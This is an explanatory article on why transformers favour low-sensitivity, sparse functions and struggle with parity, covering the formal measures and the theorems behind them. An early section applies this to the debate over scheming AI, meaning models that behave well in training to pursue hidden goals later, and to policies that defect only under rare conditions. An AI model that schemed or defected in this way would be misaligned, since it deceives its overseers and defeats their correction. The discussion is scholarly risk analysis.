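# Transformers' bias toward low-sensitivity and sparse functions, and what it says about goal-directed policies

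## Sensitivity, sparsity and the argument about schemers

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, have an inductive bias, as every learning system does. Many functions fit any given set of training examples, and training finds some of them far more readily than others. Research on small, fully controlled tasks has identified part of this bias. Transformers readily learn low-sensitivity functions, whose output seldom changes when one input symbol changes, and sparse functions, whose output depends on only a few symbols. They do badly when the output depends on every symbol at once.

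The standard hard case is parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A one-line program can do this by starting with "even" and switching the answer at every 1. Yet *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that transformers trained on 30,000 random 40-bit strings labelled with their parity struggled to fit the examples and to generalise beyond them. The transformers could learn parity for strings of up to about 20 bits. They also did well on a sparse version of the 40-bit task, in which only four fixed positions count.

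Sparse parity has a longer description than full parity because its program must also specify which four positions count. There are 91,390 ways to choose four positions out of 40, so specifying them takes about 16.5 bits in general. Full parity, which transformers fail to learn, therefore has the shorter program. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a memory along, showed the opposite pattern in the same experiments. This suggests that the order of difficulty depends on the architecture and not on the functions alone.

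Hahn and Rofin (2024) show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that parity has a simple representation, good for strings of any length, in RASP, a programming language built to mirror the operations of a transformer. It also has one in two other formalisms used to bound what transformers can express. This rules out the easy form of the reply that parity looks short only in an everyday programming language and would look long in one closer to what a transformer computes, though RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP, may not be able to express parity. All of this concerns a network that must answer in one pass. Transformers that first write out the running parity, bit by bit, learn the task well.

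### Simplicity in the debate on scheming

The gap between short description and easy learning matters because a well-known argument about AI risk relies on description length. An AI system is a schemer if it behaves well in training to gain power or pursue other goals later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) starts from the observation that a schemer and a sincerely well-behaved system look the same during training, so the inductive bias, not the training data, must determine which one results. In one of the two pictures of training he considers, the path training takes hardly matters, and every run ends at much the same solution, the simplest that fits the data. He measures an algorithm's simplicity by "the length of the code necessary to write that algorithm down".

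He then divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. Any system good enough to do well in a demanding environment needs the first two, so the comparison comes down to the objective. A model that has the intended goal as its own must contain a full specification of that goal. A model that aims at whatever its designers want needs only a pointer to their wishes, but the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every case. Both the specification and the pointer take more code as the intended goal becomes more complicated. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as acquiring gold coins. It works out as it runs that behaving well in training will help it achieve that goal, so its objective doesn't have to include the intended one. The schemer's objective therefore stays the same length however complicated the training goal is, and for a complicated enough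 training goal the schemer has the shortest code. Hubinger also gives a counting version of the argument. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so there are many more possible schemers than possible well-behaved models, and specifying one takes fewer bits.

He concedes that a bias toward fast computation would work against schemers, since a schemer has to do extra reasoning every time it runs. He puts little hope in this, because larger models that spend more computation generalise better and developers will want them.

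In section 4.3 of his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument and finds several meanings of "simplicity" in it. He calls Hubinger's version re-writing simplicity. It is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and it depends on the choice of language or machine. Theorists usually dismiss this dependence because switching machines adds only a constant, but Carlsmith does not see why a constant should be harmless here. He prefers parameter simplicity, roughly the number of weights a network uses to encode an algorithm, because training has to use weights sparingly, since those that one algorithm leaves free can help get reward elsewhere. He also warns against a trivial sense in which "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with", a usage that assumes the conclusion.

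Carlsmith grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but he doubts that the advantage is large. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes about a million parameters at most, so a schemer that could do without one would save a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs the concept, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to play along. It saves only the difference between pointing to one concept the model already has and pointing to another. With 2<sup>50</sup> concepts to choose from, an address takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model. He adds that a schemer's reasoning about when to defect may need parameters of its own. He also finds the argument's predictions odd, because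 if training really selected for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained on gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen.

Robert Kirk made a related objection in the comments on Hubinger's post. The schemer's world model must already contain a full specification of the training objective and some way for the planner to refer to it. A well-behaved model could use the same reference as its goal, so its objective would be about as short as the schemer's. The objection seems right but limited. It leaves the simplicity argument dependent on small differences between such references, and nobody knows much about those differences.

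Others reject the conclusion more broadly. Some argue that deceptive alignment is unlikely by default, because pretraining on text teaches a model what its trainers want before it has any long-term goals. On this view, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights by small local improvements, can then simply make the model pursue the goal it already understands. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), dispute the inference from "there are more possible schemers" to "training will probably produce one". Carlsmith replied that if there is positive evidence that the biases of gradient descent disfavour schemers, it deserves an argument of its own. Such an argument would have to start from measured biases.

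Parity is relevant to one step in this argument, the inference from "shorter" to "likelier". Carlsmith mentions that people sometimes support this step with the Levin bound, a theorem that caps the probability that randomly drawn weights implement a function *f* at 2<sup>−K(f)+O(1)</sup>, where K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*. He suspects that the bound is close to vacuous. Even taken at face value, it is only an upper bound. It implies that functions with long descriptions are rare, but a function with a short description can be rare too, and parity on long strings appears to be an example. Someone who shows that a schemer's code is shorter would therefore still need to explain why a transformer would find it sooner, though this does not make schemers unlikely.

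The measures defined below also differ from description length in that they are properties of a function from inputs to outputs, whereas Hubinger's simplicity is a property of the algorithm that computes the function. Two policies that act alike on every possible input have the same sensitivity, whatever their goals. A schemer and a sincere model can therefore differ in sensitivity only because of inputs on which they behave differently.

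### The measures

A Boolean function takes a string *x* of *n* bits and returns one of two outputs. Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the string *x* with its *i*-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of *f* at the input *x* is the number of single-bit flips that change the output:

$$s(f,x) = \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}.$$

Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ inputs, and maximum sensitivity is its largest value:

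$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(f,x), \qquad ms(f) = \max_x s(f,x).$$

The average and maximum sensitivity both lie between 0 and *n*. Dividing the average by *n* gives the normalised average sensitivity, which is the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a randomly chosen input changes the output. A function chosen at random from all Boolean functions has a normalised value close to one half. The sensitivity profile gives more detail by listing how many inputs have each sensitivity from 0 to *n*. If $N_j$ inputs have sensitivity *j*, the average is $2^{-n}\sum_j j N_j$.

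A trained network outputs a real number, which is then rounded to a yes or a no. For real-valued outputs, Hahn and Rofin use $\frac14\sum_i |f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})|^2$ as the sensitivity at *x*. When the outputs are −1 and +1, this is the same count as before.

A function is *k*-sparse, or a *k*-junta, if its output depends on at most *k* of the *n* bits. Flipping any other bit never changes the output, so the function's average sensitivity is at most *k*, a limit that parity over *k* bits reaches. Friedgut's theorem gives an approximate converse. If *f* has average sensitivity $s(f)$, then some function that depends on at most $2^{O(s(f)/\varepsilon)}$ bits agrees with *f* on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The bound is loose because it is exponential, but it explains why research on low sensitivity often overlaps with research on sparsity.

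Sparse functions also have short descriptions, which only need to name the *k* relevant positions and give a table of $2^k$ outputs. For *k* = 4 and *n* = 40 that takes about 33 bits, while an arbitrary table takes $2^{40}$ bits, about a trillion. Bhattamishra and colleagues state more generally that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity. The converse can fail, as it does for parity, which has a short program but the highest possible sensitivity. "Low" complexity here means low compared with an arbitrary table. A function on 40 bits that is constant except at a million randomly scattered strings has an average sensitivity below 0.0001, but a list of the exceptions takes some 20 million bits, which is tiny beside a trillion but far longer than a program for parity.

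The remaining measures need a different way of writing the function. Let each bit be +1 for zero and −1 for one, and code the outputs likewise. The parity of a group *S* of bits is then the product of its members, $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, and every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such parities in exactly one way:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\chi_S(x)\big].$$

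The numbers $\hat f(S)$ are the Fourier weights. Each measures the function's correlation with one parity, and their squares add up to 1. The Fourier degree of *f* is the size of the largest group $S$ with a nonzero weight.

Average sensitivity has a simple form in these terms:

$$s(f)=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

Flipping bit *i* changes the sign of the parities of groups that contain *i* and leaves the rest unchanged, so half the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x^{\oplus i})$ is the sum of the terms with *i* in *S*. Squaring this and averaging over all inputs gives $\sum_{S\ni i}\hat f(S)^2$, because different parities are uncorrelated. This is the influence of bit *i*, the share of inputs at which flipping that bit changes the output. Adding the influences of all *n* bits counts each group's $\hat f(S)^2$ once for every member, which gives the formula. Average sensitivity is therefore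 the average group size, weighted by $\hat f(S)^2$, so a bias toward low sensitivity is a bias toward small groups.

Noise stability disturbs all the bits together instead of one at a time. Keep each bit of *x* with probability ρ and otherwise replace it with a fresh random bit, so that it flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and call the result *y*. Then

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(y)\big]=\sum_S \rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2.$$

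The output stays the same under the noise with probability $(1+\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f))/2$. Noise multiplies the weight of each group $S$ by $\rho^{|S|}$, so the weight of large groups shrinks quickly (*Influence as soft sparsity*, 2026). If every bit flips with probability 10%, ρ is 0.8. Parity over four bits then has a stability of 0.41, while parity over 40 bits has a stability of 0.0001, so its output after the noise matches the original only about half the time. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) extends the definition to real-valued inputs with Gaussian noise, because average sensitivity does not extend as naturally to the numbers that a language model handles.

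### Four functions on three bits

A function of three bits has only eight possible inputs, so a reader can check every case by hand. The functions are "copy the first bit", AND (output one only if all three bits are one), majority, and parity.

| Function | Inputs with sensitivity 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average | Normalised | Maximum | Fourier degree | Noise stability at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
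| Copy the first bit | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| AND | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Majority | 2, 0, 6, 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Parity | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.51 |

The average sensitivity of three-bit AND is 0.75. At 111, flipping any bit turns the output off, so the sensitivity is 3. At 011, 101 and 110, exactly one flip turns the output on, so the sensitivity is 1. At the other four strings, no single flip changes the output. The total is 6, and dividing by the eight strings gives 0.75. Three-bit majority has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111. At each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two agreeing bits changes the output, so the total is 12 and the average is 1.5.

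The Fourier weights give the same answers. Majority is

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

Each squared weight is 1/4, so the average sensitivity is 3 × 1/4 for the single bits plus 3 × 1/4 for the group of three. AND has a constant term of 3/4 and seven other weights of size 1/4, so its average sensitivity is (3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3)/16 = 0.75. Parity has a single term, the product of all three bits.

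On three bits, AND, majority and parity all have degree 3, so degree alone doesn't distinguish them. Degree is the size of the largest group of bits that contributes to the function, however small its contribution. The functions' average sensitivities differ more as the string gets longer. Copying one bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length. In a majority vote, each bit has an influence of order $1/\sqrt n$, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, so the average sensitivity grows like $\sqrt n$. At 40 bits it is about 5, compared with 40 for parity. The average sensitivity of AND falls to about 7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> at that length, because almost every string is far from all ones, yet its maximum sensitivity is 40. A function that gives the same output on every string but one can therefore be almost perfectly insensitive on average and still be as sensitive as parity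 at that one string. The same pattern appears in policies that defect only under a rare condition.

### What a transformer does with a string

A transformer begins by turning each symbol, or token, into a vector that encodes both the symbol and its position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the attention step of a layer, every position *i* computes a score $a_{ij}$ for every position *j* from the two vectors concerned, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the vectors after a linear map *V*:

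$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_s e^{a_{is}}}, \qquad b_i=\sum_{j=1}^n \hat a_{ij}\,V y_j.$$

A layer runs several such averages, called heads, side by side. It adds the results to the vector already at position *i*, and a small feed-forward network processes each position on its own. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

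$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(y)=\frac{y-\mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y)+\varepsilon}}.$$

In the version of the transformer that Hahn and Rofin analyse, the prediction is a linear function of the last layer's output vector at the last position.

This averaging makes sensitive functions difficult for transformers. If the network's weights stay fixed while the string grows, each of the *n* positions gets a share of the attention of order 1/*n*, and flipping one bit moves the vectors at the other positions by an amount of the same order. Without layer normalisation, this limit holds for the whole network. A transformer can still copy the first bit if its attention scores grow with log *n*, because nearly all the weight can then go to one position. But in parity, flipping any bit must move the output from one extreme to the other, so differences of order 1/*n* have to be enlarged enough to decide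 the answer. Layer normalisation can do that when the standard deviation in its denominator is very small, but small changes in the network's weights then greatly alter the amount of enlargement. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long strings, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will on average spoil its answers. Their theorem is about how brittle such a solution is rather than how training proceeds, so it offers an explanation of why transformers have trouble learning parity but does not prove that they must.

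## What has been proved about sensitive functions

### Transformers that compute parity

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two limits on transformers of fixed size that have to handle strings of every length. These limits seemed to support the simplest explanation of the trouble with parity, which is that no setting of a transformer's weights computes it.

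The stronger limit applies to hard attention, a simplified mechanism in which each head takes only the vector at the highest-scoring position. Hahn proved that for any such transformer, on long enough strings, there is a way to fix a small share of the bits (a tenth, say) so that the output depends on at most *c* of the remaining free bits, where *c* doesn't grow with the length of the string. Parity depends on every free bit, so flipping one that the output doesn't depend on changes the right answer but not the transformer's. The transformer can therefore do no better than chance on strings with those bits fixed.

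The proof removes the layers one at a time. In the first layer, it fixes bits that attract high attention scores from many heads at once. Those heads then attend to the fixed positions, and each can respond to only a few free bits. The first layer is now a collection of functions of a few bits each, which the proof folds into the input of the second layer before repeating the process. Computer scientists in the 1980s also fixed inputs to show that shallow logic circuits of moderate size cannot compute parity. Their proofs do not seem to carry over to networks that compute with real numbers, so Hahn devised a new way of choosing which bits to fix. His method fails when a few bits can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention head can check whether a string consists only of ones by looking for a 0.

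Real transformers use soft attention, the weighted average described in the previous section. Hahn proved that changing one symbol other than the last in such a transformer's input changes the final output vector by at most *C*/*n*, where *n* is the string's length and the constant *C* depends on the network's weights. Two long strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the network's outputs for them are nearly the same. As strings get longer, its cross-entropy on parity, the average penalty for giving low probability to the right answer, therefore approaches that of random guessing.

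That does not rule out a transformer that always gets the answer right. A network that outputs 0.5001 for every odd string and 0.4999 for every even one classifies every string correctly, though its probabilities are barely better than always guessing 0.5. Hahn explained that he had no limit on accuracy for soft attention because a result as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

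Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a transformer of just this kind. It has two layers and computes parity correctly at any length. Let *k* be the number of ones, and let *n* count all positions, including a marker at position 0 where the network reads off its answer. The vector at position *i* encodes *i*/*n* and whether *i* is odd or even. In the first layer, one head gives every position equal weight, so its average is *k*/*n*. The feed-forward network then computes at each position

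$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\big].$$

This equals 1/*n* at position *i* = *k* and 0 everywhere else, so the network has marked the position whose number is the count of ones. It only remains to find out whether the marked position is odd or even. In the second layer, one head leans toward odd positions and another toward even ones, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. When *n* is even the difference is

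$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where the positive constant *c* sets how strongly the heads lean. The sign of *s* gives the parity. With *n* = 100 and *c* = 1, the size of *s* is 0.00015, and the network reports a probability of 0.50004 or 0.49996. Its answers are always right and its confidence is close to that of a coin toss, as Hahn's bound requires.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that places *s* and −*s* in two entries of a vector and zeros in the rest. Normalisation divides the vector by its standard deviation, which is proportional to the size of *s*, so the size cancels and only the sign remains. This works at every length only if ε, the small constant in the denominator, is zero. Practical implementations use a positive ε to avoid dividing by zero, so the confidence still decays as strings get longer.

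So expressive power cannot explain why transformers fail to learn parity. The short RASP program for parity had not settled whether transformers can express it, because attention in RASP spreads its weight evenly over a chosen subset of positions, which soft attention does not do, and RASP does not translate its position-wise operations into a feed-forward network. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) has since added a three-layer construction.

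Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer of the same shape to learn parity, and their construction suggests why. It works only if the one weight that computes *k*/*n* is very precise. If the string has 500 ones, an error of 0.2% in that weight moves the mark by a whole position, from even to odd, and reverses the answer. The tolerance shrinks as the number of ones grows.

### From one bit's influence to brittle weights

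Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function has this weakness. Their argument keeps track of how much layer normalisation amplifies small differences. Let $Y_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position *i* in layer ℓ just before normalisation, and let σ² be the variance of its entries. Normalisation multiplies differences by

$$N_i^{(\ell)}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2\big(Y_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big)+\varepsilon}}.$$

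For a network with *L* layers, Hahn and Rofin take the largest factor in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results:

$$\mathrm{Blowup}(x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\max_i\big(1+N_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big).$$

The first step is to limit how far attention can shift when one bit flips. Earlier limits held for every string but grew exponentially with the size of the attention weights. Hahn and Rofin remove this dependence in the first layer by excluding a few strings. Some exceptions are unavoidable. For example, a head may give 1s a high score and 0s a low score. Adding another 1 to a string that already has many hardly changes where the attention goes, but flipping any bit of the all-zeros string moves nearly all the attention to that bit. A network can use such a head to compute OR ("is there a 1 anywhere?"), which has sensitivity *n* at the all-zeros string and almost none on average.

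The theorem sets aside at most a share *H*/*n*² of all strings, where *H* is the number of heads per layer. On every other string,

$$\frac{s(f,x)}{C\sqrt{n\log n}}\ \le\ \mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Blowup}(x^{\oplus i})^2 .$$

Here *f* is the function the network computes, *s*(*f*, *x*) is its sensitivity at *x*, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is *x* with bit *i* flipped. The constant *C* grows with the network's weights, and it grows exponentially with the attention weights above the first layer. A network can therefore be very sensitive at a typical string only if it has large weights or if normalisation amplifies strongly at that string or its neighbours. The inequality does not constrain a function whose sensitive inputs all fall within the excluded share, as they do for OR on long strings.

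Averaging over all strings gives what Hahn and Rofin number Corollary 5. Flipping bit *i* only pairs the strings up, so the average over neighbours is the same as the average over all strings, and

$$C\cdot\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big]\ \ge\ \frac{s_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}.$$

$\mathbb E_x$ is the average over all $2^n$ strings, and $s_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity of *f* at length *n*. The last term accounts for the excluded strings and goes to zero as *n* grows.

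For parity, $s_n(f)=n$, so the main term on the right is $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, which is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. These values mean little on their own because *C* can be enormous, but their growth implies that if the weights stay fixed, the amplification has to increase without limit as the strings get longer.

Majority has an average sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$, so the right-hand side does not grow and the corollary does not require the average amplification to grow. The inequality for single strings does require growth where the vote is close. If a string has one more 1 than 0s, flipping any of the 1s changes the outcome, so its sensitivity is slightly above *n*/2, and the amplification at or around such strings has to grow roughly like the fourth root of *n*. These strings are too common for the excluded share to cover them all. Copying the first bit has an average sensitivity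 of 1, which requires no growth in amplification.

Hahn and Rofin's fourth example is the mean, which outputs the average of the bits (coded as −1 and +1) as a real number. Flipping one bit changes the output by only 2/*n*, so the average sensitivity is 1/*n*. The corollary again requires no growth.

The second main result, Theorem 6, connects amplification to sharpness. Let θ be the list of the network's weights, leaving out the positional encodings, and let $T_\theta(x)$ be its output. Add to θ a change Δ of length ρ in a random direction. The sharpness at length *n* is the mean squared change in the output:

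$$\mathrm{Sharp}_{\rho,n}(T_\theta)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and each position's vector has *d* entries, with *d* greater than 12*L*. Then

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \mathrm{Sharp}_{\rho,n}(T_\theta)\ \ \ge\ \ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n(T_\theta)}{2n}\;-\;L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

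The "liminf" is the limit as *n* grows or, if the quantity never settles, the lowest value it keeps coming close to. Ω(*d*) means a quantity at least proportional to *d*, so the last term is negligible in a wide network. The width condition is easy to meet. Hahn and Rofin give the example of LLaMA 7B, a language model whose vectors have 4,096 entries. It has 32 layers, so 12*L* is only 384.

The theorem first takes the string length to infinity for a weight change of fixed size, and only then shrinks the change. So however small the change is, there is a length beyond which it does serious damage on average. The theorem doesn't imply that a tiny change does any damage at a length of 40.

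For parity, $s_n/n$ is 1. Because parity's outputs are exactly −1 and +1, the factor 2 drops out and the bound is 1, apart from the negligible term. A network would have a mean squared error of 1 if it output 0 on every string, or if it gave the opposite answer on a quarter of strings and the correct answer on the rest. For majority, the first bit and the mean, $s_n/n$ goes to zero, so the bound is trivial and the theorem gives no reason to expect brittleness.

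In the proof, the brittleness arises because normalisation amplifies strongly only when all the entries of a vector are nearly equal, and such vectors lie close to a single line in *d*-dimensional space. A small random change to the weights almost never leaves a vector that close to the line, so the amplification afterwards is modest. The inequality for single strings then caps the sensitivity at roughly $n^{1/2+6L/d}$. This grows more slowly than *n* exactly when *d* exceeds 12*L*, which explains the width condition.

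The last step is to show that a drop in sensitivity changes the answers. Parity has all its Fourier weight on the group of all *n* bits, while a function of low average sensitivity has little weight on large groups, so the two must disagree on many strings.

Hahn and Rofin conclude that weights computing parity at every length must be exactly right, because the slightest error causes failure at some length. This would explain why transformers trained on short strings do not extend parity to long ones. They also note that, on average over randomly chosen training sets, the same bound holds for sharpness measured on the training examples alone. A training method that tends toward flat solutions would then generalise with limited sensitivity even if no two training examples were neighbours. They rely on other research for whether gradient descent has this tendency.

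Hahn and Rofin's appendix shows that parity is a short combination of operations that transformers learn easily. The computation checks, for each 1 in the string, whether there are more ones up to and including it than after it. The check succeeds for a strict majority of the ones exactly when the number of ones is odd. With four ones it succeeds at the last two, only half of them, and with five it succeeds at the last three. Parity is thus a majority vote over the results of other majority votes. Each of the two levels contributes an average sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$, and these multiply to give *n*. Joining two short programs adds their lengths but can multiply their sensitivities. Hahn and Rofin do not rule out that description length in a language like RASP also influences what transformers learn.

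### Random weights and inputs where no flip matters

Another way to study the bias is to ask how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) confine the weights to a bounded region and require a margin, meaning that the network's output must be at least some fixed ξ > 0 for one answer and at most −ξ for the other. A transformer whose outputs shrink toward zero as inputs get longer eventually fails to meet this margin.

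If ε is positive, as it is in practice, a transformer with fixed weights can compute only constant functions once the strings are long enough. A positive ε limits the amplification in each layer, so flipping one input bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by the string's length. On long enough strings, this change is less than the 2ξ that separates the two answers, but any function that isn't constant has some string at which a flip changes the answer. This result excludes parity, but it also excludes majority, which transformers learn well. Kövér and colleagues therefore treat this case as a warm-up and concentrate on ε = 0, where the amplification has no limit.

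Their main result, Theorem 4.5, concerns weights drawn uniformly at random from the region. With probability 1, and for all sufficiently large *n*, the resulting network has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs of sensitivity zero, that is, strings where no single flip changes the answer. The proof begins with one fixed string. Random weights rarely bring the variance before normalisation close to zero, so the effect of a flip shrinks with length until it can no longer carry the output across the margin. A standard lemma from probability theory (Borel–Cantelli) then extends the result to all large lengths at once.

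The weights that produce a function with fewer sensitivity-zero inputs than this form a set of measure zero, so a random draw of weights has probability zero of producing one. Parity is one of these functions, since all its inputs have sensitivity *n*.

This bias comes from the architecture, not just from how many Boolean functions of each kind exist. Kövér and colleagues compare a random transformer with a function chosen by tossing a coin for every string. In the coin-toss function, each string has sensitivity zero with probability $2^{-n}$, so there is one sensitivity-zero input on average, and the chance of having any is about 63%. A random transformer has at least polynomially many such inputs with probability 1.

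The theorem excludes the task of copying the first bit as firmly as it excludes parity, because every input has sensitivity exactly 1 rather than zero. It also excludes every sparse parity. Yet transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues reply that their result is asymptotic, and that sensitivity-zero inputs may become unavoidable only at lengths beyond those that occur in practice.

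Arithmetic supports the reply. For a network with 4,096 entries per vector and 32 layers, the exponent in the theorem is about 59. At 100 bits, the formula would require about 10<sup>118</sup> sensitivity-zero inputs, but only about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length exist. The guarantee cannot take effect below roughly 535 bits, and the theorem does not imply that it takes effect just above that length.

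Kövér and colleagues disagree with Hahn and Rofin about the first bit because their results allow different things to change as strings get longer. In Chiang and Cholak's transformer for copying the first bit of a string of length *n*, the attention weight on the first position is $e^c/(e^c+n-1)$, where *c* is how much higher that position scores than the rest. With *c* = 5, the weight is 60% at *n* = 100 and 13% at *n* = 1,000. If *c* grows with log *n*, the weight does not fade. Hahn and Rofin's theorem permits this growth in the first layer because its constant *C* leaves out that layer's attention parameters. Kövér and colleagues rule it out by keeping all parameters in one fixed region. The fading matters in practice, since Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained to copy the first bit of short strings often fail on long ones.

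"Measure zero" also applies only in the limit of increasing length. At any one length, the settings that succeed have positive volume, because a network that copies the first bit with some margin still does so after a small enough change to its weights. The theorem implies that this volume shrinks toward zero as the length increases.

The theorem does not exclude majority, which has exponentially many sensitivity-zero inputs because most votes are not close. But this does not prove that transformers can learn majority. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume of weight space, and they leave open whether having many sensitivity-zero inputs guarantees learnability.

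A constructed example suggests that a function can have many inputs with sensitivity zero and still be one that transformers compute only in a brittle way. The function outputs the parity of the remaining bits when the first two bits are both 1, and zero otherwise. Every string that begins with 00 has sensitivity zero, so at least a quarter of all strings do. But the function's average sensitivity is *n*/4, and Theorem 6 implies that any wide transformer that computes it on long strings is brittle. The two measures also disagree about the function that outputs the first bit, which has an average sensitivity of only 1 but no inputs with sensitivity zero.

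| Function | Average sensitivity | Must average amplification grow with length? (Corollary 5) | Must the solution be brittle? (Theorem 6) | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Excluded for random weights? (Theorem 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | *n* | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Majority | order $\sqrt n$ | No | No | Exponentially many | No |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | No | No | None | Yes |
| Mean | 1/*n* | No | No | Not applicable (real-valued output) | Not applicable |

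A "No" in the table means only that the theorem does not rule out an easy solution. None of these theorems proves that training will find one.

### Fourier degree, learning speed and curvature

If transformers are biased toward low average sensitivity, they should also be biased toward functions built from the parities of small groups of input bits. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The model replaces soft attention with linear attention, which uses the scores, rescaled by a fixed factor, as attention weights. The proof also assumes the kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is so wide that training hardly changes any single weight. Such a network learns like a linear model with fixed features. A kernel *K*(*x*, *y*), which measures how similarly the network represents two inputs,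 determines which functions it learns quickly and which slowly.

Their Proposition 2.1 shows that the kernel depends only on how many bits two inputs have in common. As a result, the network learns each parity in the target's Fourier expansion at its own rate, and this rate depends only on the size of the group. Writing $\mu_k$ for the rate (the eigenvalue) of groups of size *k*, they prove

$$\mu_0\ge\mu_2\ge\mu_4\ge\cdots,\qquad \mu_1\ge\mu_3\ge\mu_5\ge\cdots .$$

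Larger values mean faster learning. Vasudeva and colleagues call this a weak spectral bias because it orders the even sizes and the odd sizes separately, so it doesn't settle whether the network learns the parity of two bits faster than the parity of three. The inequalities also allow ties, so neighbouring sizes within each ordering may be learned equally fast. The proof relies on earlier work on spectral bias in neural networks generally. It also drops the softmax, and so the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, which the other theorems depend on. For both reasons, the result is poor evidence for anything specific to transformers, such as their difference from LSTMs on parity.

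Their Proposition 2.2 links sensitivity to robustness against the noise that defines noise stability, with ρ again the probability of keeping a bit. If *f* has maximum sensitivity *ms*(*f*), the probability that the output changes is at most

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\rho^{\,ms(f)^2}\big).$$

This follows from the formula for noise stability. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that the Fourier degree is at most the square of the maximum sensitivity. No group in the expansion is larger than the degree, so noise multiplies each term by at least $\rho^{ms(f)^2}$. For three-bit majority at ρ = 0.8, the bound is 0.30 and the true probability is 0.14. The bound is useless for functions that are extremely sensitive, but only on rare inputs. For AND on 40 bits, it is almost exactly one half, although noise hardly ever changes the output.

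Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connect Fourier degree to sharpness and to performance on new inputs. They construct a transformer without layer normalisation that computes a sum of ω parities, each over *D* bits, where ω is at most the string length. For each parity, the first attention layer selects the *D* bits and averages them. A feed-forward network then converts the average into "even" or "odd", and a second attention layer adds up the results.

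The conversion becomes harder as *D* grows. The average always lies between 0 and 1, but the output has to switch between even and odd at each of the average's *D* + 1 possible values. With more bits, the feed-forward network therefore needs steeper slopes, and small changes to its weights matter more. Lintilhac and Shaikh measure this effect with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which is large when the loss curves steeply around the solution. For their construction, the trace is at most of order $\omega D^3$, so doubling *D* can raise this limit eightfold.

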